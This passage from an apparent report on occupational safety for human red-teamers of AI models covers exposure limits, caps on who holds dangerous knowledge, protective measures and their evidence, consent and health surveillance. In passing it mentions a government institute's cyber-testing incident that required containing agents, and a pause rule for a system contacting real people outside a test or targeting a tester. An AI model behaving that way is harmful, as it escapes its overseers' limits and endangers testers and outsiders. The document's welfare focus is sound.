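She then sets an action level at half the limit, as OSHA does for many chemicals. The action level is the exposure at which checks or extra protection begin. At 2.5 hours in a week, someone talks to the tester about how the work is going, and at 5 hours the tester moves to other work.

The first factor also lets her set limits for mixed work. If an hour of producing counts as two hours of reviewing, and each tester's weekly limit is 10 reviewing hours, someone who reviews for four hours can also write prompts for three.

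With factors of 3 and 3 instead of 2 and 2, the limit falls to 20 ÷ 9, or about 2.2 hours a week. If the test plan needs 240 hours of work on violent content over the four weeks, the developer needs 12 testers at 5 hours a week, but 27 at 2.2 hours. Spreading the same work over more people reduces the total harm if people can absorb a few hours without lasting effects, but leaves it unchanged if harm rises in proportion to hours.

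The weakest part of the calculation is its starting dose of 20 hours a week. A toxicologist would want to start from a dose that had caused no harm, but most of Gauthier's moderators worked at or below that level, and those in Seattle still had more severe PTSD symptoms than the comparison group. Under the chemical rule, a starting dose that may already be harmful requires dividing the limit by another factor. A factor of 3 would lower it from 5 hours to about 1.7.

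The match with the unions' five hours is also a coincidence. Neither figure comes from measured harm, so they don't confirm each other. A manager who wanted ten hours could have reached that figure fairly honestly by leaving out one factor.

### The charge of false precision

A critic could say that this calculation is guesswork, because its inputs are a company's rule with no known basis and two factors that nobody has measured. Small changes to those factors can more than halve the result. Staff may also treat the result as a boundary between safe and unsafe, and so ignore a tester at 4.9 hours but overreact to one at 5.1.

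The first complaint is right that the number is only a rough estimate. Maier (2011) describes drug companies' bands as typically order-of-magnitude estimates, and this calculation deserves no more confidence than that. The manager should write "about five hours", not 2.2, and record that the defensible range runs from one or two hours to perhaps ten.

Without a numerical limit, the release date determines how long testers are exposed. For some moderators, that has meant ten hours a day. If a written limit includes the factors behind it, a tester can ask why the factor for producing is 2 and not 3, and a researcher can try to measure it. The calculation also shows where research would help most. A good study comparing producing with reviewing would settle one factor for every red team, whereas a panel using formal elicitation could only estimate it.

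The second complaint is harder to answer, because people do treat limits as safe levels. The action level helps a little, since it prompts managers to check on a tester well before the tester reaches the limit. The rule of keeping exposure as low as reasonably achievable also helps, since it is based on the assumption that hours below the limit still carry some risk. If a developer can't get its managers to follow either, the limit may do more harm than good.

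### Capping holders and copies of dangerous knowledge

A limit on hours does little to keep testers from learning dangerous information, because a tester can read a working protocol in ten minutes, well below any action level. A strict cap can even spread the information further, since a manager who enforces it will bring in more testers, and each of them may learn the protocol.

The developer should cap holders and copies instead. If each of n holders has a chance p of leaking the protocol in a year, and the holders leak independently of each other, the chance of at least one leak is:

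1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Nobody has measured p, the chance that any one holder leaks the knowledge in a given year. If it were 0.5%, the chance of at least one leak in a year would be about 3% with six holders and 26% with sixty. Over five years, if none of the holders forgets the knowledge, the chance would rise to about 14% with six and 78% with sixty.

The same calculation can include copies. Suppose the six testers' work leaves ten copies in logs, reports and backups, each with a 0.2% chance of leaking in a year. The total chance rises from 3% to almost 5%, and deleting copies would lower it.

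The assumption of independence is the most likely to fail. If the main danger is that a thief breaks into one shared server, the chance of a leak hardly depends on whether six people or sixty can log in, so the formula overstates how much risk each extra holder adds. The formula could also understate the risk if people in a large group take less care because they assume someone else is being careful. Using the same p for every holder is a simplification too, because holders differ.

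Even so, the comparison between six and sixty supports a need-to-know rule more than it supports any limit on hours. In the four-week test, the manager could let all six testers share the violent content but let only two see the biology results. On the same assumptions, the yearly chance with two holders is about 1%.

### Tightening, relaxing and expiry

The manager should write the rules for changing a provisional limit before the test begins, when nobody yet knows whom they will inconvenience.

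Weak evidence should be enough to tighten the limit. Suppose six testers each answer a short distress questionnaire every week, and 10% of comparable office workers show serious distress. A rule that tightens the limit whenever at least one tester shows serious distress would have a 47% chance of being triggered even if the work were harmless. Requiring at least two would lower that chance to 11%, but if the work raised the rate to 30%, the rule would miss it about 42% of the time. A reasonable compromise is to immediately reduce exposure for the first tester who shows serious distress, and halve the limit for everybody if a second shows the same signs.

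The manager should also tighten the limit, even without any sign of harm, if the model changes in a way they didn't allow for. A text model that gains a realistic voice is a new hazard, so the old limit on hours no longer applies.

Relaxing the limit should require much more evidence than tightening it. Six testers can't provide that evidence, since even sixty unharmed testers can't rule out a 5% risk. The developer would need to pool records from many tests and follow testers for months afterwards, including those who left. The testers in these records must also have worked close to the limit, because good health after one hour of testing a week is weak evidence that five hours is safe. When the evidence is good enough, the limit should rise in small steps. Someone who isn't responsible for the release date should decide whether to raise it.

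Finally, the limit should have an expiry date, such as the end of the four weeks. Otherwise an improvised number could become a standard that people follow out of habit. When the limit expires, the manager has to renew or replace it and give reasons. If she does neither, a stricter default should apply, such as the 2.5-hour action level. If the limit lapsed with nothing to replace it, a busy developer would have a reason to put off the review.

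The cap on how many people may know the protocol should stay in force after the test ends. The developer should keep the list of people who know it, and remove names only when the information becomes public or harmless.

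## Protective measures and the evidence that they work

A tester who keeps to a limit of five hours a week still spends five hours reading violent material. An employer can make those hours less harmful, or make some of them unnecessary. Researchers have tested several ways of doing this on moderators, journalists, crowdworkers and hospital staff, but apparently not on red-teamers.

### Skipping tests and automating them

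The hierarchy of controls begins with elimination, which here means that nobody sees the material. Before each test, the manager can ask what the developer would do differently depending on the result. If the developer has already decided not to release a model's image generator, there is no need to test how graphic its images can get. The manager can also ask whether another team has already logged the outputs she needs. But skipping a test that would have changed a decision only moves the risk from the testers to the public.

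A developer can also have one model write the attacks and another score the replies. Ganguli and colleagues describe an earlier system of this kind, which found offensive remarks about particular groups and leaks of private training data.

Pendse and colleagues object that automation could make the remaining human work worse. Automated attacks may miss whatever is rare in their training data, so people would have to look for the strangest and most disturbing outputs. For example, a tester might read 100 outputs a day, 10 of them graphic. If software then takes over the routine cases, 40 of every 100 remaining outputs might be graphic. A tester who still reads 100 a day would then see four times as many graphic outputs, even if the team as a whole sees fewer.

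The developer should therefore cut each person's reading time as software takes over more of the screening. Someone also has to check a random sample of the outputs that the software passed as harmless. Most of these will be dull, so mixing them into the queue makes a tester's day less intense.

### Stand-ins, text and prepared prompts

The next option is substitution. A red team can ask a model about a harmless microbe that is about as hard to grow as the dangerous one, just as Hong and colleagues gave their participants harmless organisms. The testers learn nothing dangerous, but the developer has to assume the model would do equally well with the real pathogen.

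Testers can sometimes read a one-sentence description of a generated image, written by software, and open the image only if the description leaves doubt about whether the model broke a rule. Nobody seems to have measured how much this helps testers or how often the descriptions would be wrong.

Prepared prompts spare testers from writing the provocations themselves, which reassured one of the red-teamers whom Zhang and colleagues interviewed. But testers who are limited to a fixed list can't follow up on a weakness they find. A reasonable compromise is to start with the list and ask testers to write their own prompts only where it has revealed a weakness.

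### Blurring, greyscale and drawing filters

Most experiments on protecting reviewers test engineering controls that change how an image looks. *Fast, Accurate, and Healthier* (Das, Dang and Lease, 2020) compared six ways of showing images to crowdworkers, with about 100 workers for each. Every worker sorted three violent, three sexual and three harmless images. A medium blur that workers couldn't remove lowered their accuracy by 11.5 percentage points, and a strong one by 27. But when workers could clear a small patch of a strongly blurred image by moving the mouse over it, they were as accurate as with no blur.

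Das and colleagues report that adjustable blurring also reduced the emotional impact of the task. Each worker saw only nine images, so the result shows little about people who do such work for weeks.

In an earlier study with more realistic conditions, *Testing Stylistic Interventions to Reduce Emotional Impact of Content Moderation Workers*, Karunakaran and Ramakrishan tried greyscale and blurring on Google's reviewers as they worked through real queues. Greyscale improved the reviewers' mood, and they still caught the most violent images. Blurring irritated them, although they could hover over an image to see the original. The two studies may disagree because removing blurs is more of a nuisance over a whole shift than over nine images.

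AI can also redraw an image in another style. Sarridis, Papadopoulou and colleagues tested this in *Mitigating Viewer Impact from Disturbing Imagery using AI Filters* (2023) by asking 107 people, mostly journalists and human rights investigators, to rate their feelings about filtered and original images. A filter that turned a photograph into a grey drawing reduced negative feelings by about 30%, and 97% of participants could still describe what the image showed. Only 6.5% could do so when the whole image was blurred. A filter imitating a Renaissance painting reduced negative feelings by 38%, but some participants found the filtered image itself disturbing.

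These percentages are a poor guide to which filter is best, because Sarridis and colleagues measured feelings about each filter with a different photograph. Before filtering, the photograph used for the painting filter scored 3.1 out of 5 for distress, while the one used for the coloured-drawing filter scored only 2.0, which left less room for improvement. Participants could also see that an image had been filtered, and some may have reported the relief they expected to feel.

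Video is harder to soften because it moves and has sound. *Exploring intervention techniques to alleviate negative emotions* reports one online experiment and two controlled studies of six techniques for video moderators. Turning the video into a cartoon and showing positive videos between the videos under review both significantly reduced negative emotions.

On this evidence, a red team that tests images should show them in greyscale by default and let testers reveal colour when they need it. The default matters because people often ignore optional tools. In Zhang and colleagues' survey, 24 of the 67 respondents could switch off video but never did. Respondents rated controls for video and audio speed as the most useful tools, at 4.1 out of 5.

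None of this helps much with text, which is what many red-teamers read. Blurring a written threat does not make it less frightening once the tester has deciphered it. Software could summarise a long reply and show the full text only on request, but the tester would then be judging the summary instead of the reply. A summary would also be unsuitable for checking whether a laboratory protocol works.

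Pendse and colleagues suggest using separate computer profiles and chat applications for red-teaming. No study appears to have tested whether this reduces distress, but the separation takes little effort and also helps protect testers' identities from the system.

### Breaks, rotation and pay

Administrative controls change how people work. Breaks are the most obvious one, but filling them with pleasant pictures may achieve little. *Awe versus aww* tested whether images of baby animals or spectacular landscapes during breaks would reduce the strain on more than 300 experienced moderators as they judged 200 invented social media posts. The build-up of negative emotion probably cancelled most of the benefit. People who had worked as moderators for longer felt worse.

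This result doesn't necessarily contradict the video experiments, in which positive clips did help, because those experiments measured short-term emotions. A clip can lift someone's mood for a few minutes without undoing the effects of years of moderation.

Rotation moves testers between harmful and neutral work. OSHwiki's 2026 article on online content reviewers recommends it, along with frequent compulsory breaks and temporary moves to queues of milder content, but cites no trial of these measures. Rotation is a poor fit for biology tests because it would spread dangerous knowledge to more people.

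Managers should also track who is assigned which material. One of Zhang's interviewees wanted diverse teams but warned that repeatedly seeing offensive claims about one's own group can have a long-term effect. If a team gives its only Jewish tester every antisemitism test because of her expertise, she carries a burden that counting hours would not measure.

How workers are paid affects whether they use these protections. OSHwiki advises companies to make sure workers don't bypass safeguards to earn more or finish faster. Workers paid by the item lose money when they take breaks, skip items or slow a video down, so employers should pay them for their time, including breaks.

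Testers can also work in pairs, with one writing prompts and the other reading the replies, and swap roles or stop when either needs to. At least one red-teamer in Zhang's study usually processed content with the team. But pairing doubles the number of people who see each output, so it makes most sense where isolation is a greater danger than the material.

### De-roling and debriefing

Personal measures come last in the hierarchy. The one most specific to red-teaming is de-roling, which actors use to separate themselves from a character after a performance. Pendse and colleagues describe an actor thinking of the character as a different person, a friend from whom the actor has borrowed certain traits. A red-teamer who has spent the morning writing as a white supremacist may not want to think of the character as a friend, but can still treat him as a separate person, such as a coworker.

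Journalists who handle violent images use rituals similar to de-roling, such as imagining putting on a raincoat before a session. No trial appears to show that de-roling prevents harm in actors, journalists or red-teamers. It takes little effort and is unlikely to hurt anyone, but it can't justify longer hours.

Actors also debrief, by talking together about how it felt to play a part. This differs from psychological debriefing, in which a professional asks people to describe a traumatic event and their reactions to it soon afterwards, often in a single session. Researchers have tested psychological debriefing thoroughly, with poor results. Suzanna Rose and colleagues reviewed 15 trials in 2002 and found that a single session with an individual neither reduced distress nor prevented PTSD.

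In one of those trials, debriefing may even have done harm. Jonathan Bisson and colleagues randomly assigned burn patients to debriefing or no debriefing. Thirteen months later, 26% of the debriefed patients had PTSD, compared with 9% of the others. The debriefed group had worse burns and more distress to begin with, which could explain part of the difference.

Group sessions for working teams have had slightly better results. In Michelle Tuckey and Jill Scott's trial of 67 volunteer firefighters, those who had a group debriefing drank less alcohol afterwards and reported a better quality of life, but the session had no significant effect on post-traumatic stress. NICE, which issues clinical guidance in England, advises against using psychological debriefing to prevent PTSD.

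OSHwiki nevertheless recommends regular psychological debriefings for content reviewers, both individually and in groups. The trials mostly tested a single session after a single event, so they don't directly contradict this recommendation. But requiring a group of testers to describe the worst thing they saw every week would be a mistake. A voluntary meeting about how the work is going, in which nobody has to describe an image, would be safer.

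### Playing Tetris after trauma

Some trauma researchers have had better results with Tetris, a computer game in which players rotate falling blocks and fit them together. The theory is that the game uses the same visual part of the mind that stores a traumatic image, so playing while the memory is active weakens the image.

Iyadurai, Blackwell and colleagues (2017), in *Preventing intrusive memories after trauma via a brief intervention involving Tetris*, tested this in an emergency department with 71 people who had been in a road accident within the past six hours. Half briefly recalled the worst moments and then played Tetris for about 20 minutes, while the others filled in a written log. Over the next week, the Tetris group averaged about 9 intrusive memories and the control group about 23. By one month, the groups' symptoms no longer clearly differed.

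A later trial is closer to red-teaming because it involved trauma at work. Its participants were 86 intensive-care staff with intrusive memories from the COVID-19 pandemic. Four weeks later, the treated staff had a median of one intrusive memory a week, compared with ten for those still waiting for treatment. The waiting group received nothing, so expectation or attention could explain some of the difference. *A guided single session intervention to reduce intrusive memories of work-related trauma* also tested one guided session with healthcare workers. Before playing, they recalled the specific image that troubled them.

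*A summary review of the development of using a brief imagery-competing task* stresses that nobody expects Tetris alone to reduce intrusive memories. The game is one part of a procedure that includes the memory reminder, so an employer can't get the same effect just by providing a games console. Verbal tasks have had inconsistent results and may increase intrusive memories in some cases, so a tester shouldn't assume that a crossword would work instead.

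In the hypothetical four-week test, the procedure might help the contractor who keeps remembering a generated image of a mutilated child. It is poorly suited to a tester who feels guilty about writing persuasive propaganda, because that tester may have no image to weaken.

### Colleagues and counsellors

The evidence for informal support comes mainly from surveys. According to Pendse and colleagues, Spence and colleagues found that moderators who talked to their colleagues were less distressed, as were those whose employer made mental health services available. Moderators who used the services were not significantly less distressed than those who didn't. Counselling may still help, because the people who seek it are often the ones who feel worst. Talking to colleagues may look more helpful than it is, because distressed people tend to withdraw.

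Pendse and colleagues propose paying former moderators to act as peer supporters for red-teamers, because they would understand the work without long explanations. The Royal Navy has tested a scheme in which trained colleagues look out for distress after a traumatic event. Neil Greenberg and colleagues compared 12 warships, some with the scheme and some without, and found no effect on sailors' mental health and no harm. Few traumatic events happened during the trial, so it was unlikely to detect a benefit.

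Counselling has stronger evidence as a treatment than as a precaution. Trauma-focused therapy helps many people who already have PTSD, but that doesn't mean everyone exposed to violent material needs it. Respondents in Zhang and colleagues' survey rated professional support 3.9 out of 5, about the same as keeping a journal and slightly below disconnecting from work. One interviewee called the sessions a waste because the counsellor wasn't allowed to discuss problems outside work. Another liked group therapy because it showed that others had the same reactions.

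Moderators have also avoided counsellors for fear that their employer would find out, or that the details of their work would traumatise the counsellor. An independent clinic would address both fears if it promised confidentiality in writing and its counsellors had experience of trauma work.

### What companies have done

Anthropic's 2022 red-teaming study describes in unusual detail how a developer looked after its testers. Before the study began, Ganguli and colleagues interviewed people who had protected moderators at large technology companies. They then warned testers about the content and explained why they were collecting it. They also encouraged testers to take breaks, go for walks, limit their time on the task and alternate it with milder jobs.

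The strongest protections applied only to the smaller group who reviewed transcripts. Anthropic paid them at least $20 an hour and gave them a shared chat channel with the researchers. It recruited most of the attackers through Amazon's Mechanical Turk and paid them between $7.50 and $9.50 for every five conversations. At the speed Anthropic expected, that was at least California's minimum wage, but attackers who took long breaks earned less per hour.

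The interface also increased the attackers' exposure. After each message, it showed two replies and asked the attacker to pick the more harmful one, which doubled both Anthropic's chances to catch bad behaviour and the amount the attacker had to read.

In May 2020 Facebook agreed to settle a lawsuit brought by moderators, which covered more than 11,000 of them in the United States. Without admitting wrongdoing, it agreed to pay $52 million, mute audio by default, show videos in black and white, and offer weekly sessions with a licensed counsellor to moderators who saw graphic content every day. Anyone who asked for an urgent session would get one by the next working day. The greyscale requirement fits Google's findings, and moderators have told researchers that sound makes material much harder to bear. The settlement didn't require a controlled comparison, so it produced no evidence of how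 well the measures worked.

AI developers have mostly described their safeguards in general terms. According to Pendse and colleagues, OpenAI's 2024 paper on external red-teaming stresses mental health resources, fair compensation and informed consent. Microsoft's AI red team wrote in 2025 that its members need to be able to disengage and get mental health support. Statements like these don't show how many testers use the support or whether it works.

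Outsiders cannot see clearly how the largest developers and government institutes look after their testers in 2026. AISI announced changes after its cyber-testing incident, but they were meant to contain the agents. A contractor choosing between two developers would have to ask each about counselling, sick pay and the right to stop.

### Consent to an unknown hazard

A tester can't give informed consent to a harm that nobody has thought of, but she can agree to work under uncertainty if the employer is honest about it. American rules for research on human subjects address the same problem by requiring researchers to describe the foreseeable risks and, where appropriate, to say that there may be others they can't foresee. Where appropriate, researchers must also say that they will tell participants about significant new findings that might affect their willingness to continue. These rules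 generally don't cover employees doing their ordinary work, but a developer could adopt them.

For the four-week test, the manager could tell each tester:

- which kinds of content the test will try to produce, with examples at two or three levels of severity that the tester can choose not to open
- what happened to people who tested earlier models, including how many left and how many the developer lost track of
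- what nobody knows, such as whether long conversations with this model change people's beliefs
- which protections are in place and how good the evidence for them is
- what the tester will have to keep secret afterwards

Her warning about the biology test has to stay general, since a detailed one could itself be a hazard.

A warning at the top of the screen lets staff choose whether to view the material, but it doesn't seem to reduce the hazard for those who do. Victoria Bridgland and colleagues combined 12 studies of content warnings in 2023 and found that the warnings didn't make people less upset by what followed, and made them more anxious beforehand.

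Consent given on the first morning also goes out of date. If the model turns out in the second week to be far more persuasive than anyone expected, the testers are no longer doing the job they agreed to. The manager should then stop the testing, explain the finding and ask for consent again. She should also ask every week even if nothing has changed, because testers know far more about the work after five days than before they started.

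A right to refuse is of little use if testers lose money or reputation by using it. An employee who refuses needs other work at the same pay, and a contractor needs payment for the time already booked. Testers should be able to refuse without giving a reason, and to tell someone who doesn't decide on promotions or future contracts. The developer also has to pay the vendor when a contractor refuses, since otherwise the vendor has an incentive to send people who never refuse. If nobody has refused in a year of tests, the manager should find out whether testers believe they can.

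Consent doesn't remove the employer's duties. In Britain, for instance, a contract can't exclude liability for injury caused by negligence, so a signed consent form would not excuse a developer that left out a cheap precaution.

### Health surveillance

Health surveillance means planned, repeated checks on exposed staff to detect harm early. It needs a baseline, because some testers will be distressed before they start. Before the test and then every week, a clinic could give each tester the CORE-10, the ten-question distress scale that Spence and colleagues used. A high score should lead to a clinical interview, since many people who score high on questionnaires turn out not to have a disorder.

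Mental health screening alone is not enough to protect staff. Roberto Rona and colleagues tested it on about 10,000 British military personnel who had returned from Afghanistan. Some platoons received computer-generated advice tailored to their answers, and others received general advice. One to two years later, the tailored advice had neither improved mental health nor led more people to seek help. This suggests that a red team member who scores badly should talk to a clinician and have less exposure, rather than just receive an automated message with a helpline number.

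The results must also be confidential, or people won't answer honestly. Christopher Warner and colleagues compared the official health screening of an American combat brigade with an anonymous survey of soldiers from the same brigade. In the anonymous survey, soldiers reported problems such as depression and PTSD two to four times as often.

With only six testers, if the clinic tells the manager that one person is seriously distressed, she can probably guess who it is. The clinic should therefore keep the scores to itself and tell her only what to change, for example that a tester should not work on violent content this week. Occupational physicians already do this when they report which tasks someone is fit for without giving a diagnosis.

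Using software to look for distress in testers' typing or conversations may lead testers who know about it to hide their reactions, even where such monitoring is lawful. According to OSHwiki, under the EU's Platform Work Directive, digital labour platforms should not use automated monitoring to process data on workers' emotional or psychological state.

Health surveillance has to continue after the contract ends. Four weeks is too short for a PTSD diagnosis, and in some people the full disorder appears only after six months or more. Checks after one, six and twelve months would be reasonable, and the developer should pay contractors for the time. Without pay, those who respond may mostly be people who still work there, and the healthy worker effect would distort the results.

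Contractors may also work for several developers. Someone who stays within a five-hour weekly limit at each of three companies could be exposed for 15 hours a week without any of the companies knowing the total. Britain addresses a similar problem in radiation safety by having certain workers who enter other employers' radiation areas carry a passbook that records their dose. A similar record for red-teamers could list hours and kinds of content without naming the model or including health information.

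### A procedure for the six testers

The table combines these measures for the four-week test. "Tested" steps are supported by a trial or comparison in some other group, "borrowed" steps are already in use in another field, and "judged" steps rest on reasoning alone.

| When | Step | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Before | Drop any test whose result would change no decision | Judged |
| Before | Explain the known and unknown hazards, and offer other work at the same pay | Borrowed from research ethics |
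| Before | Have an outside clinic take a baseline | Borrowed from occupational health |
| Before | Set the provisional limit on hours, and list who may see the biology results | Judged |
| First three days | Start with two testers while the other four wait | Borrowed from drug trials |
| Every session | Show images in greyscale, with colour on request | Tested on Google's reviewers |
| Every session | Mute sound until the tester turns it on | Borrowed from content moderation |
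| Every session | Begin with prepared prompts, and write new ones only to follow up a weakness | Judged |
| Every session | Leave 15 paid minutes at the end for de-roling | Borrowed from acting |
| Every week | Repeat the clinic's questions and ask again for consent | Borrowed from occupational health and research ethics |
| After a bad session | Offer time off and a colleague to talk to, with no compulsory debriefing | No debriefing: tested on trauma patients; the rest: judged |
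| If an image keeps returning | Have the clinic offer the guided Tetris procedure | Tested on accident patients and hospital staff |
| Afterwards | Tell testers what the developer fixed because of their work | Judged |
| Afterwards | Have the clinic contact all six after one, six and twelve months | Borrowed from occupational health; intervals judged |

The staggered start comes from a drug trial that went wrong. In London in March 2006, six healthy volunteers received a new antibody within about an hour of one another, and all six became critically ill. Regulators then advised researchers to wait between dosing the first volunteers. For red-teamers, a three-day delay can reveal only problems that appear quickly, such as panic or a defective filter. Guilt or a changed belief could take much longer to appear.

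A single tester should stop as soon as they ask to or the clinic advises it, on full pay in either case. The manager should pause the whole test if any of the following happens:

- a tester is in immediate danger, for example of suicide
- the model shows a hazard that the testers had not agreed to face
- a protection fails, such as a content filter or access to the clinic
- the system contacts a real person outside the test, or targets a tester
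- a third tester shows serious distress, after the exposure cuts that the first two would already have triggered

The last condition rarely causes a false alarm. If 10% of comparable office workers are seriously distressed and the work is harmless, three or more of the six testers would be seriously distressed only about 1.6% of the time. But if the work raises the rate to 30%, this condition would miss the harm about 74% of the time. The manager therefore can't treat fewer than three cases as a sign that the test is safe, and has to act on the first one.

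After a pause, someone who isn't responsible for the release date should take advice from the clinic and decide whether to resume. Each tester then has to agree again. If the two contractors refuse and can't be replaced in time, the developer should extend the schedule or run a smaller test, because giving their hours to the remaining four testers would push those four towards their limits.
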